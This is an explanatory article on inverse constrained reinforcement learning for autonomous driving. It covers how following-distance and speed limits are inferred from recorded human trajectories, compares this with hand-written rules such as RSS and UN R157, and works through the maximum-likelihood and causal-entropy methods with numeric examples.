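# Learning driving constraints from human trajectories for reinforcement-learning vehicles

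## What does it mean to learn a driving constraint from human trajectories?

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer limits on behaviour from examples of that behaviour. In driving, these methods use the movements of cars to infer limits such as a top speed or a minimum distance to the car ahead. Engineers then train a driving program to stay within these limits.

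Such methods are needed because ordinary reinforcement learning trains a program, by trial and error, to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Suppose a simulated car on a motorway is rewarded for reaching its exit quickly. It can shorten the trip by speeding, or by tailgating a slower car to take the first opening in the next lane, and it will learn both habits if nothing in the training discourages them. Human drivers also want to reach their exits, but most of them hold their speed down and leave room in front even though the trip takes longer. ICRL treats this as a sign that they are obeying a constraint.

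### The decision problem

The *ego vehicle* is the car that the program controls. Its *state* at each moment includes its own speed and lane and the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. It takes an *action*, such as braking or steering left, and receives a *reward*, a number that engineers define to be high when the car makes good progress. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the car observes to an action. A *trajectory* is one vehicle's sequence of states and actions over time.

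*Demonstrations* are the trajectories from which a method infers constraints. They can come from people or from a simulated expert, which is a program that researchers train using the true constraint. The two sources are easy to confuse because the field's best-known driving benchmark uses recorded human driving for the surrounding traffic but takes its demonstrations from a simulated expert.

To keep limits apart from rewards, researchers attach a second number to each state and action: a cost, which is high when the car breaks the limit. This turns the task into a constrained Markov decision process. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem in a form that, without an extra term they include to keep the policy somewhat random, comes to this:

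$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\, c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at time step $t$, $r$ is the reward, $c$ is the cost function and $\varepsilon$ is the budget. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later events count for less. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all trajectories the policy might produce. The goal is to collect as much reward as possible while keeping the average total cost at or below $\varepsilon$.

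The size of the budget determines how strict the limit is. For example, the cost could be 1 for every time step that the ego vehicle spends less than one second behind the car ahead, and 0 otherwise. A budget of zero makes the constraint hard, so no trajectory may contain such a step, while a budget above zero makes it soft, so individual trajectories may break it. If the budget is 2 and costs are not discounted, a policy that keeps its distance on nine trips out of ten and spends 15 steps too close on the tenth satisfies the constraint, because its average cost is 1.5.

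Whether the constraint is hard matters a good deal for following distance. When another car cuts in, the driver behind has a short gap for a few seconds without having chosen it. A hard constraint consistent with a recording of this has to permit the short gap, so it also permits a policy to close up to the same gap on purpose.

### The inference loop

In ordinary constrained reinforcement learning, engineers know the cost function and look for the policy. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) instead starts from demonstrations, usually takes the reward as known, and looks for the cost function.

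Liu and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a small grid in which an agent has to find the shortest path from a start to a goal. In the first round, the policy is trained without constraints and goes straight across a region that the expert in the demonstrations went around. The algorithm therefore forbids that region and trains the policy again. The new path is a shorter detour than the expert's and crosses another region that the expert never entered, so the algorithm forbids that region too. The rounds continue until the policy's path matches the demonstrations.

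*How To Not Drive* (Rezaee and Yadmellat, 2021) summarizes an early method for learning constraints, which Scobee and Sastry published in 2020. The method starts with no constraints. For each demonstration, it computes the best trajectory from the same starting point under the current constraints. It then counts how often these trajectories visit each pair of state and action, forbids the most visited pair that appears in no demonstration, and repeats the process with that constraint added.

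On the motorway, the first unconstrained policy might drive at 200 km/h, five metres behind the next car. No recorded driver does this, so the algorithm forbids it, and the next policy is slightly less extreme. Counting works only when the possible states and actions form a short list, but no two traffic scenes are quite alike. Methods for driving therefore use a neural network that can score any combination of state and action. Often this network is a feasibility function, which learns to score how permissible an action is in a given state, from 0 to 1.

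The loop can find a limit only if breaking it would increase the policy's reward. For example, hardly anyone drives at walking pace on an empty motorway, but neither does a policy rewarded for arriving early, so comparing the two teaches the algorithm nothing about minimum speeds. ICRL methods look for a small set of prohibitions that accounts for the demonstrations, because forbidding everything absent from them would fit the data perfectly but also rule out every safe manoeuvre that wasn't recorded. Most of these methods use a likelihood calculation to choose the set.

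### The recordings

Nearly all the human trajectories in this field come from cameras above the road. The oldest set in common use comes from Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM), a US Department of Transportation programme that collected data for traffic simulation. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *US Highway 101 Dataset* (2007), eight synchronised cameras on a 36-storey building filmed about 640 metres of the Hollywood Freeway in Los Angeles from 7:50 to 8:35 a.m. on 15 June 2005. The agency's *Interstate 80 Freeway Dataset* (2006) covers 45 minutes of traffic on about 500 metres of Interstate 80 in Emeryville, filmed two months earlier by seven cameras on a 30-storey building. Software then located every vehicle in the video at each tenth of a second.

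For *The highD Dataset* (2018), Krajewski, Bock and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University later moved the camera to a drone. They hovered a consumer quadcopter beside motorways around Cologne in 2017 and 2018 and made 60 recordings at six sites. Drivers hardly notice the drone, so the recording does not change how they drive. A neural network detected the vehicles in each frame of the video, which ran at 25 frames a second. Compared with hand-made labels, the average error in a vehicle's position was below 3 centimetres in each direction. For every vehicle in every frame, highD gives the position, speed, acceleration and lane, and identifies the surrounding vehicles. It also gives the distance and time gap to the vehicle ahead, which are needed for a following-distance constraint.

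Krajewski and colleagues compare their data with the two NGSIM freeways. The last two rows below follow from their totals by division.

| | NGSIM (two freeways) | highD |
|---|---|---|
| Length of recording | 1.5 hours | 16.5 hours |
| Stretch of road in view | 500–640 m | 400–420 m |
| Vehicles | 9,206 | 110,000 |
| Total distance driven | 5,071 km | 45,000 km |
| Total driving time | 174 hours | 447 hours |
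| Average speed | 29 km/h | 101 km/h |
| Average time in view per vehicle | 68 seconds | 15 seconds |

The two datasets therefore contain very different driving. NGSIM recorded rush-hour congestion, and Krajewski and colleagues found no vehicle with an average speed above 75 km/h, although the speed limit was 105 km/h. An algorithm that inferred a top speed from these drivers would learn a value that reflected the traffic density in 2005. By contrast, *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021), which searched highD for test scenarios for automated lane keeping at up to 60 km/h, notes that highD contains mainly faster traffic and that recordings of traffic jams would have suited the purpose better.

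NGSIM also has errors that can distort learned constraints. Its tracking software sometimes assigned two cars driving side by side to the same lane, which appears in the data as a collision. These false collisions are especially harmful to a method that treats every recorded state as permissible, because it would learn that collisions are allowed. Unrealistic speeds and accelerations are also common, particularly where one camera's view gives way to the next. Cleaned versions exist, but Krajewski and colleagues cite a re-examination by Coifman and Li, who concluded that filtering alone cannot repair many of the errors.

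Two further datasets from Aachen cover other kinds of road. exiD holds more than 16 hours of traffic at seven motorway entries and exits, where drivers have to merge. Tactics2D's *exiD (LevelX)*, a documentation page for a driving-simulation toolkit, lists 92 recordings, with speed limits of 100 km/h at two sites and 120 km/h at one, and no limit at the other four. The exiD data include each vehicle's speed and acceleration along and across the road. *The inD Dataset* (Bock, Krajewski and colleagues, 2019) describes ten hours of city traffic recorded at four Aachen intersections with no traffic lights and a 50 km/h limit. It reports more than 11,500 road users, including over 5,000 pedestrians, cyclists and the like, but the comparison table in *DLR Urban Traffic Dataset* gives a total of 13,599.

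To turn a recording into demonstrations, a researcher picks one vehicle as the ego vehicle. Rezaee and Yadmellat, using recordings of human drivers on the Hollywood Freeway, did this for every vehicle at every frame that had enough seconds of recording after it. They treated the vehicle's positions over the next few seconds as its actions and the surrounding cars as the state. When their algorithm tested a different manoeuvre for the ego vehicle, the other cars kept to their recorded paths. The flaw in this method, called log replay, is that other drivers don't brake if the ego vehicle swerves in front of them. Rezaee and Yadmellat argue that a trained model should end up driving much as the human did, so the recorded reactions will be about right. This is reasonable for the finished policy, but less so for the early rounds of the loop, when the policy drives quite differently from any person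 and the algorithm determines what to forbid.

All these files lack much that matters to a driver, most obviously weather. The highD group filmed only in sunny, windless conditions between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., and the inD group chose times with good light and low wind. NGSIM comes with weather data, but each freeway was filmed on a single day. Newer collections cover weather better. For example, a motorway dataset from Lower Saxony by DLR, the German Aerospace Center, includes local weather, road surface temperature and the thickness of the water layer on the road.

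Trajectories also don't show what the driver intended. A driver who slows in the right-hand lane may be about to leave the motorway or may be making room for someone else, and the positions look the same. Since ICRL needs a reward for every drive, the researcher has to guess the goal. Rezaee and Yadmellat use the lane the human driver occupied five seconds later, and reward their planner for ending up near it.

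*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) puts the chance of a fatal accident at about one in a million per hour of human driving. At that rate, the 447 hours of driving in highD had roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance of including one. The data do include near misses, which Krajewski and colleagues trace mostly to tailgating and risky lane changes. But the recordings cannot show which of the short gaps would have led to a crash if the car in front had braked hard.

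### Writing the limits by hand

Some driving limits don't have to be inferred from data this patchy, because the law already states them. The posted speed limit is public and exact, and it does not depend on whether the people in a recording obeyed it. The law can also set following distances. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, sets the minimum distance at the car's speed multiplied by a minimum time gap, which comes from a table and depends on speed. The text that Lexploria reproduces also covers cut-ins, after which the car must restore the distance at the next opportunity, without harsh braking unless there is an emergency. The rule first applied at up to 60 km/h, and an amendment that took effect in January 2023 raised the ceiling to 130 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021).

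Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) goes further and derives the distance from physics. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, as a mathematical reading of the legal duty to take reasonable care. Mobileye's *rss explained the five rules for autonomous vehicle safety* presents its first rule as a formal version of the advice to new drivers to stay two to three seconds behind the car ahead. Imagine that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as one may reasonably expect. The rear car takes a moment to respond, during which it may even be accelerating, and then brakes at a moderate rate until it stops. The safe distance is the smallest one at which the two do not touch:

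$$d_{\min} = \left[\, v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho\, a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2\,b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\max}} \,\right]_+$$

The speeds of the rear and front cars are $v_r$ and $v_f$, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates at no more than $a_{\text{accel}}$ during that time and then brakes at no less than $b_{\min}$, while the front car brakes at no more than $b_{\max}$. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third gives its braking distance, and the last gives the front car's braking distance. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero.

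RSS is attractive because it comes with a proof. Whenever the distance falls below $d_{\min}$, the rear car must brake as the definition prescribes until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show by induction, from one safe moment to the next, that a car that always does this never hits the car in front, as long as the car in front neither brakes harder than $b_{\max}$ nor reverses. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) repeats the argument for motion along the lane in KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems, and extends the guarantee to executable code. No amount of recorded driving gives this kind of assurance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that it would take about 30 billion miles of test driving to show statistically that a car causes no more than one fatality in a billion hours, and that any change to the planning software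 would mean starting again.

The proof does not specify the parameter values. For illustration, take two cars at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a response time of one second, an acceleration of 2 m/s² and a front car that brakes at no more than 8 m/s². If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 6 m/s², the safe distance is 60 metres, a time gap of two seconds. At 4 m/s² it is 103 metres, or 3.4 seconds, and on a busy motorway other cars would keep filling a gap of that size. *ScenePilot* (2026) attributes the caution of RSS distances mainly to these allowances for response time and weak braking. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off, noting that if the front car is assumed to be able to stop instantly, every car ahead counts as a stationary obstacle and traffic cannot flow. They want regulators to set the values, and they allow for different ones on wet or icy roads.

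Some researchers take the values from recordings instead. *eRSS-RAMP* (2024) cites earlier work that chose RSS parameters from highD, and *SafeCast* (2025) estimates acceleration and braking limits from the past trajectories of surrounding traffic, because these limits vary with the road surface, vehicle and driving style. This already learns a constraint from trajectories, with the form of the rule fixed in advance. For plain car-following, it looks like a stronger competitor to ICRL than a fixed gap, since estimating four numbers takes far less data than training a neural network, and an engineer can inspect the numbers. However, drivers recorded in fair weather and without emergencies brake much less hard than they could, which can make the estimate of $b_{\max}$ too low and the safe distance too short.

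The case for ICRL is better where nobody knows the form of the rule. Rezaee and Yadmellat give the example of a fixed clearance for passing parked vehicles, which works on most streets but leaves the planner with no permissible path on a narrow one. A predefined gap for merging can fail in the same way. In *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning*, Hu, Chang and Wang (2025) similarly conclude that engineers can verify rule-based planners but cannot prepare them for every situation. Liu and colleagues add that the right gap in a merge depends on speed, congestion and weather. The recordings include speed and congestion but mostly not weather, so a constraint learned from highD cannot adjust for rain any more than a fixed number can.

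### Copying the driver or learning the reward

Behaviour cloning uses no limits. It trains a model to predict the action the human driver took in each state. Training requires no reward function, no guess about where the driver was going, and no simulator, so the flaw of log replay does not affect it. The model also learns habits that nobody would think to specify, such as easing off early when brake lights come on far ahead. Behaviour cloning is probably the first method to try for anyone who only wants a car that drives like the people in the recording.

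A cloned policy recovers poorly from small mistakes. If it brakes a fraction too late, it may end up closer to the next car than any driver in the data. It then has no example to follow, so its next action is likely to be worse, and the errors compound. Liu and colleagues list this as a main drawback of cloning, along with the difficulty of moving a cloned policy to an environment with different dynamics. A policy that trains by trial and error under a constraint has practised getting out of such positions. Cloning also doesn't produce a separate statement of the limit, so an engineer cannot extract the following distance from a cloned network, check it against the law and install it in another car.

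Inverse reinforcement learning is more closely related to constraint learning. It also works backwards from demonstrations, but it infers a reward. Tailgating then lowers the driver's reward, and the policy weighs that penalty against everything else. One serious argument that a reward is enough is that the best policy in the constrained problem also maximises a single combined score, the reward minus a suitable multiple of the cost. In a 2024 study discussed by Liu and colleagues, Hugessen and colleagues explored learning that score directly with standard inverse reinforcement learning, which makes training more stable.

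Liu and colleagues object that a penalty and a prohibition lead to different behaviour once conditions change. In their example, the shortest path to a goal is worth 10 points and runs through a certain state, while a second path avoids that state and is worth 9. The experts always take the second path. A prohibition on the state explains this, and so does a penalty of, say, 1.5 points, which reduces the shortest path's value to 8.5. If the second path is then worth only 8, the policy still avoids the state under the prohibition but passes through it under the penalty, because 8.5 is more than 8. Most people would want the prohibition if the state stands for driving two metres behind a lorry, but the penalty is the better description if it stands for a slightly uncomfortable lane change, which a driver in more of a hurry might well accept.

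Rezaee and Yadmellat also prefer constraints for a practical reason. A learned constraint can be added to an existing motion planner as a module, and engineers can keep adjusting the planner's other goals without retraining anything. The drawback is that the method has to take the reward as given. They consider this acceptable in driving because they think it is relatively easy to describe a good trajectory (smooth, close to the speed limit, in the intended lane) and hard to specify what the surrounding traffic rules out. But any restraint that the written reward doesn't explain ends up in the constraint. If a driver holds 100 km/h to save fuel and the reward doesn't include fuel use, the algorithm will infer a speed limit of 100 km/h.

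## How can a limit be inferred from drivers who never state it?

A traffic recording leaves out many things that its drivers could have done. Some are missing because a limit ruled them out, and others because nobody had a reason to do them. To tell the two apart, most ICRL methods use a probability model of the driver to calculate how often an unconstrained driver would take an action. The higher that frequency, the more strongly the action's absence from the recording suggests a limit.

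### A probability for every drive

Liu and colleagues rely on bounded rationality, the idea from decision theory that people tend to settle for satisfactory choices. Their model gives every permissible trajectory some probability, and gives more to those with higher rewards. If it assumed that drivers always choose the trajectory with the highest reward, one slightly clumsy drive would refute it.

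The principle of maximum entropy determines how much more. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is, and the principle is to pick the most spread-out distribution that fits the data, which adds as few further assumptions as possible. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a justification from game theory. If an adversary may choose the true distribution from all those that fit the data, the maximum-entropy choice keeps the forecaster's expected loss as low as possible. It has an exponential form, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) uses to infer rewards:

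$$p(\tau)=\frac{e^{\beta r(\tau)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{\tau'} e^{\beta r(\tau')}$$

Here $r(\tau)$ is the total reward of trajectory $\tau$, and $Z$ is the sum of the numerators over all trajectories, which makes the probabilities sum to 1. $\beta$ sets how strongly drivers favour trajectories with higher reward. When $\beta$ is zero they choose at random, and as it grows they get closer to always choosing a trajectory with the highest reward.

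Suppose a driver picks one of four gaps to the car ahead and keeps it for the whole trip. Shorter gaps get the driver there sooner, so gaps of 10, 20, 30 and 40 metres have rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0. With $\beta$ equal to 1, each extra point of reward makes a gap $e$ (about 2.7) times as likely to be picked. An unconstrained driver picks the 10-metre gap about 64% of the time.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the preprint of their 2020 conference paper, added constraints to this model. A constraint set $C$ gives every trajectory that breaks it a probability of zero and rescales the rest:

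$$p(\tau\mid C)=\frac{e^{r(\tau)}\,\mathbb{1}_C(\tau)}{Z(C)},\qquad Z(C)=\sum_{\tau'} e^{r(\tau')}\,\mathbb{1}_C(\tau')$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}_C(\tau)$ is 1 if the trajectory respects the constraints and 0 if it doesn't. Scobee and Sastry leave out $\beta$ by assuming that the scale of the reward already reflects it. Forbidding some trajectories doesn't change the relative odds of the rest, so a 20-metre gap is still 2.7 times as likely as a 30-metre gap when the 10-metre gap is forbidden.

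| Gap | Reward | No constraint | 10 m forbidden | 10 m and 40 m forbidden | Recorded drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 3 | 64% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 20 m | 2 | 24% | 67% | 73% | 7 |
| 30 m | 1 | 9% | 24% | 27% | 3 |
| 40 m | 0 | 3% | 9% | 0% | 0 |

### Measuring the evidence for a limit

The last column of the table shows invented data from ten drives. Without a constraint, the probability of exactly these ten choices is about 1 in 36 million. Forbidding the 10-metre gap raises it to about 1 in 1,200, making the data about 30,500 times as likely. Forbidding the 40-metre gap as well multiplies the probability by only about 2.6, even though no driver chose either gap.

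The difference follows from the likelihood, which is the product of the probabilities of the $N$ demonstrations:

$$p(\mathcal{D}\mid C)=\frac{1}{Z(C)^N}\prod_{i=1}^{N} e^{r(\tau_i)}\,\mathbb{1}_C(\tau_i)$$

The method takes the rewards as given, so a constraint that permits every demonstration changes only $Z(C)$. The best such constraint forbids the trajectories nobody drove that have the highest total probability under the current model. If that probability is $q$, forbidding them multiplies the likelihood of the $N$ demonstrations by $(1-q)^{-N}$. For the 10-metre gap, $q$ is 0.64. For the 40-metre gap, it is 0.09 once the shorter gap is forbidden, which is about one drive in ten, so seeing none is unremarkable. Avoiding a behaviour is therefore stronger evidence of a limit when the rewards make that behaviour more attractive.

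An earlier method by Chou, Berenson and Ozay looked for possible constraints in the places that higher-reward trajectories pass through but the demonstrations don't. Scobee and Sastry point out that this method had no principled way to rank the candidates, so they rank each one by how likely it makes the demonstrations.

Because of the indicator, a single demonstration at 10 metres reduces the likelihood of that prohibition to zero, no matter how many thousands of drivers kept their distance. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that the method can learn a constraint only if no demonstration violates it.

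Maximizing likelihood alone also produces too many prohibitions. Forbidding something that no demonstration contains can only raise the likelihood of the demonstrations, so the likelihood is highest when everything unseen is forbidden, whereas ICRL methods look for a small set of prohibitions.

Scobee and Sastry consider three ways to keep the set of inferred constraints minimal. An engineer can supply a library of plausible constraints, which works if the library contains the true constraint. A penalty on the size of the set is more general, but the number of possible sets doubles with every candidate, so 100 candidates give about $10^{30}$ sets. They chose the third way, which is to add constraints one at a time and stop early.

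### Adding one constraint at a time

Their candidates are single states, single actions and single features, where a feature is a measurable property such as being within 10 metres of the car ahead. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Start with no constraints, and calculate how probable each trajectory is.
2. For each candidate that no demonstration breaks, add up the probability of all trajectories that would break it.
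3. Take the candidate with the largest total and recalculate the probabilities with it forbidden.
4. If the new probabilities match the demonstrations better by more than a set threshold, keep the constraint and return to step 2. Otherwise discard it and stop.

Step 2 counts each trajectory once, however long the violation lasts. A drive that spends a minute at a 10-metre gap counts the same as one that spends a second there, because forbidding that gap would rule out both.

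Step 4 measures the match by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. In the four-gap example, forbidding 10 metres reduces the divergence from 1.13 to 0.10, an improvement of 1.03. Forbidding 40 metres as well reduces it to 0.002, a further improvement of 0.09. Scobee and Sastry used a threshold of 0.1 in their experiments, so the algorithm would keep the first constraint and stop before adding the second, because the second improvement is below the threshold.

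They chose this measure because, unlike the likelihood, it doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations. With 100 drives in the same proportions, forbidding 40 metres would make the data about 12,500 times as likely, which is hard to attribute to chance, but the improvement in KL divergence would still be 0.09 and the algorithm would still stop. The threshold is a judgement about which constraints affect behaviour enough to matter, so the algorithm can miss a real limit that rarely affects behaviour.

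Adding constraints one at a time can miss a combination that works better, but the loss is limited. The first two constraints added rule out at least 75% of the probability that the best possible pair would rule out. This guaranteed share falls towards 63% as more constraints are added.

Scobee and Sastry first tested the algorithm on 100 simulated trajectories through a nine-by-nine grid. It recovered constraints of all three kinds but missed a prohibition on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was to the right, so an unconstrained agent would rarely make that move either. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the algorithm matched the data closely but inferred many constraints that did not exist.

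The second test used human demonstrations, though not from driving. Sixteen volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor, and the algorithm had to find the obstacle from their paths. It correctly placed one in the middle of the floor. It missed some of the one-square-foot cells that the obstacle covered, but the cells it marked made the missed ones unlikely to be visited. It also marked three cells that were free.

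In this experiment, the volunteers had also walked across the empty floor, and Scobee and Sastry inferred the reward from those walks. Any change once the obstacle was there could reasonably count as its effect. But nobody has a recording of the same motorway drivers without traffic rules or a fear of crashing, so researchers have to write the driving reward themselves.

### Replacing the list with a neural network

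The greedy algorithm needs a finite list of states. One solution is to divide a continuous system into cells, as *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) did for a pendulum with two state variables. The inferred constraints transferred well to the original system. Traffic has many more variables, such as the speeds and positions of the nearest cars. Dividing just ten of them into ten intervals each would give ten billion states.

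Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, therefore replaced the indicator with a feasibility function $\zeta_\theta(s,a)$, a neural network with parameters $\theta$ that outputs scores between 0 and 1. The score of a whole trajectory is the product of the scores at each step, so one clearly forbidden action is enough to rule out a drive. Many scores slightly below 1 can also make the product small. Ten seconds of driving at highD's 25 frames a second has 250 steps, so a score of 0.99 at each step gives a trajectory score of only 0.08.

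With the network in place of the indicator, the average log-likelihood of the $N$ demonstrations is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\beta r(\tau_i)+\log\zeta_\theta(\tau_i)\Big]-\log\int e^{\beta r(\tau)}\,\zeta_\theta(\tau)\,d\tau$$

The first part rises when the network gives the demonstrations high scores. The integral is the new $Z$, and it falls when the network gives low scores to trajectories with a high reward. Nobody can compute this integral over all possible drives. Training only needs its gradient, though, meaning the direction in which to adjust $\theta$, and that turns out to be much simpler:

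$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[g(\tau)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[g(\tau)\big],\qquad g(\tau)=\nabla_\theta\log\zeta_\theta(\tau)$$

Here $g(\tau)$ is the direction of change in $\theta$ that raises the score of trajectory $\tau$ fastest. The first average is over the demonstrations and the second is over drives by a policy $\pi_\theta$. The reward of the demonstrations drops out because it doesn't depend on $\theta$. Differentiating the logarithm of the integral gives an average in which each trajectory counts in proportion to $e^{\beta r(\tau)}\zeta_\theta(\tau)$. Those proportions are the trajectories' probabilities under the maximum-entropy policy $\pi_\theta$ for the current constraint, so an engineer can estimate the average by training that policy and sampling its drives in simulation. The gradient subtracts this average from the one over the demonstrations,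 so each update raises the scores of the demonstrations and lowers those of the policy's drives.

In the four-gap example, let the network start with the same score for every gap. The policy then behaves as if it had no constraint. For the logarithm of each score, the gradient is simply the share of demonstrations at that gap minus the share of policy samples:

| Gap | Demonstrations | Policy samples | Gradient |
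|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.00 | 0.64 | −0.64 |
| 20 m | 0.70 | 0.24 | +0.46 |
| 30 m | 0.30 | 0.09 | +0.21 |
| 40 m | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.03 |

The update lowers the score for a 10-metre gap about 20 times as strongly as the score for a 40-metre gap. As the 10-metre score falls, the policy chooses longer gaps more often, and the differences between its share of each gap and the recorded share shrink. The updates stop when the shares match.

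Matching the recorded drives exactly requires more than finding the limit. With only the 10-metre gap forbidden, the model predicts more drives at 30 and 40 metres combined than the recording contains, and its ratio of 20-metre to 30-metre drives is slightly off. To reproduce the recorded ratio of seven to three, a network that could set each score freely would lower the score for 20 metres to 0.86 of the score for 30, even though 20 metres is allowed and most of the drivers chose it. The lower score would only correct for a small error in the reward or chance variation in ten drives. A feasibility score slightly below 1 is therefore poor evidence of a limit.

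To keep the constraint set small, Anwar and colleagues add a penalty to the objective:

$$R(\theta)=-\delta\sum_{\tau}\big|1-\zeta_\theta(\tau)\big|$$

The sum covers both the demonstrations and the policy samples, and $\delta$ ($0 \le \delta < 1$) sets the term's strength. The term is zero when the network permits every drive and becomes more negative as scores fall, so maximising it favours scores near 1. Liu and colleagues print the term with a plus sign in an objective to be maximised, but that would favour forbidding more, so a minus sign fits the term's purpose.

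This penalty is a weaker safeguard than the greedy algorithm's stopping rule. If engineers average it over the samples, as they do the likelihood gradient, it weakens the pushes against 10 and 40 metres by the same fraction while the two scores are equal. Neither push disappears, so enough training could still lower both scores. A network may still permit the 40-metre gap mainly because the push is weak and because networks tend to give similar scores to similar inputs, such as 30 and 40 metres.

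Each update to the constraint requires samples from a policy that respects the latest version, and retraining the policy every time is slow. Anwar and colleagues instead reuse old samples and weight each one by the ratio of its new score to its old score. If the score for 10 metres has halved, an old sample at 10 metres counts half as much. This weighting becomes unreliable once the constraint has changed a lot, so they stop updating the constraint and retrain the policy when the KL divergence between the old and new policies exceeds a threshold.

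They tested the method on simulated robots with simulated experts and no human data. In two of the tests, a four-legged and a two-legged robot could move backwards more easily than forwards, but the true constraint forbade going more than three units backwards. Both learned to perform about as well as the expert. A simple classifier, trained to tell the expert's trajectories from those of an unconstrained policy, did much worse. This suggests that retraining the policy under each new constraint is worth the extra computation. However, Liu and colleagues report that when the policy and the expert visit the same states, the updates pull the network in opposite directions, which slows training and can make the network mark safe states as forbidden.

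### Traffic that nobody can predict

The formula with $e^{r(\tau)}$ is exact only when an action always has the same outcome, a limitation that Scobee and Sastry acknowledge, as do Anwar and colleagues. On a road, the outcome of a lane change also depends on whether the driver behind makes room, and the formula treats a lucky outcome partly as if the driver had chosen it.

In a made-up merge, staying in lane earns a reward of 1. Squeezing into a short gap earns 3 if the other driver yields and −3 if the attempt ends in hard braking, each with probability one half. The average reward for squeezing in is 0, so a sensible driver usually stays. But if the model weights each trajectory by $e^{r(\tau)}$ times the probability of its outcome, the successful merge gets far more weight than the failed one, because $e^3$ is about 20 and $e^{-3}$ is about 0.05. The model then predicts that an unconstrained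 driver squeezes in 79% of the time.

A model that is too optimistic about other drivers exaggerates the evidence for a limit. If ten recorded drivers all stay in lane, forbidding squeezing in makes the data about 5 million times as likely under such a model. A model that compares average rewards predicts squeezing in 27% of the time, and the factor is then only 23. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) describes the same fault in general terms, as an agent that assumes it has some influence over chance, and corrects it by holding the outcome probabilities fixed.

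The entropy also has to change, because maximising the entropy of a whole trajectory would credit a driver for picking actions with unpredictable results. Gleave and Toyer's primer splits this entropy into two parts, one from the random outcomes and one from the driver's choices. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the credit for unpredictable results "bonus entropy". Causal entropy leaves it out and adds up only the uncertainty in each action given the current state, so no choice can depend on future events. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the two entropies are the same when outcomes are certain.

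McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, used causal entropy to infer constraints. Their driver model works backwards from the end of the trip:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big],\qquad V(s)=\log\!\!\sum_{a\ \text{permitted}}\!\! e^{Q(s,a)},\qquad \pi(a\mid s)=e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}$$

$Q(s,a)$, the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, is the immediate reward plus the average value $V$ of the states $s'$ that might follow. This average accounts for chance, while the exponentials apply only to the driver's own choice among permitted actions. In the merge example, $Q$ is 1 for staying and 0 for squeezing in, which gives the 27%. Forbidding an action removes a term from the sum and lowers $V$. The drop in $V$ at the start of the trip measures how much more likely the demonstrations have become, and a single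 backward pass computes this drop for every candidate constraint.

A driver can't guarantee that nobody will cut in, so a rule against ever having a short gap would forbid most driving. McPherson and colleagues use chance constraints, which cap the probability that an action leads to a forbidden state. On a motorway, such a rule might forbid lane changes with more than a 5% chance of ending less than 10 metres behind another car. The method sets each cap as low as the demonstrations allow. Unless that would leave some state with no permitted action, the cap equals the greatest risk that any demonstrator took, so one reckless driver in the recording would raise it for everyone.

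Their test used 100 simulated demonstrations in a grid where each move had a 10% chance of going in a random wrong direction. The first three constraints raised the likelihood sharply, and by the fifth the algorithm had found all the true ones. The sixth was false and lay at the edge of the area the demonstrations covered. The gains had already dropped off after the fourth, so a stopping threshold set to exclude the sixth could easily have excluded the true fifth as well.

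The method needs the probability of every outcome in advance, and its running time grows with the cube of the number of states. Both make it poorly suited to motorway traffic. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2023) replaces the table of states with neural networks and the known probabilities with a simulator. Its policy maximises reward and causal entropy while matching the average features of the demonstrations. The cost function is a weighted sum of these features. Training again compares the policy's drives with the recorded ones, and raises a feature's weight when that feature is more common in the policy's drives. A second network can learn the features.

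Baert and colleagues compared plain and causal entropy in a grid where moves sometimes didn't go as chosen, using demonstrations from a simulated expert. With little randomness, the methods based on plain entropy also worked. As the randomness increased, they failed, while the causal version broke the constraints only slightly more often. A later version of their paper adds a method that samples unsafe trajectories and solves for the constraints that would exclude them. This method recovered the true constraints every time when moves were certain, but not when they were random.

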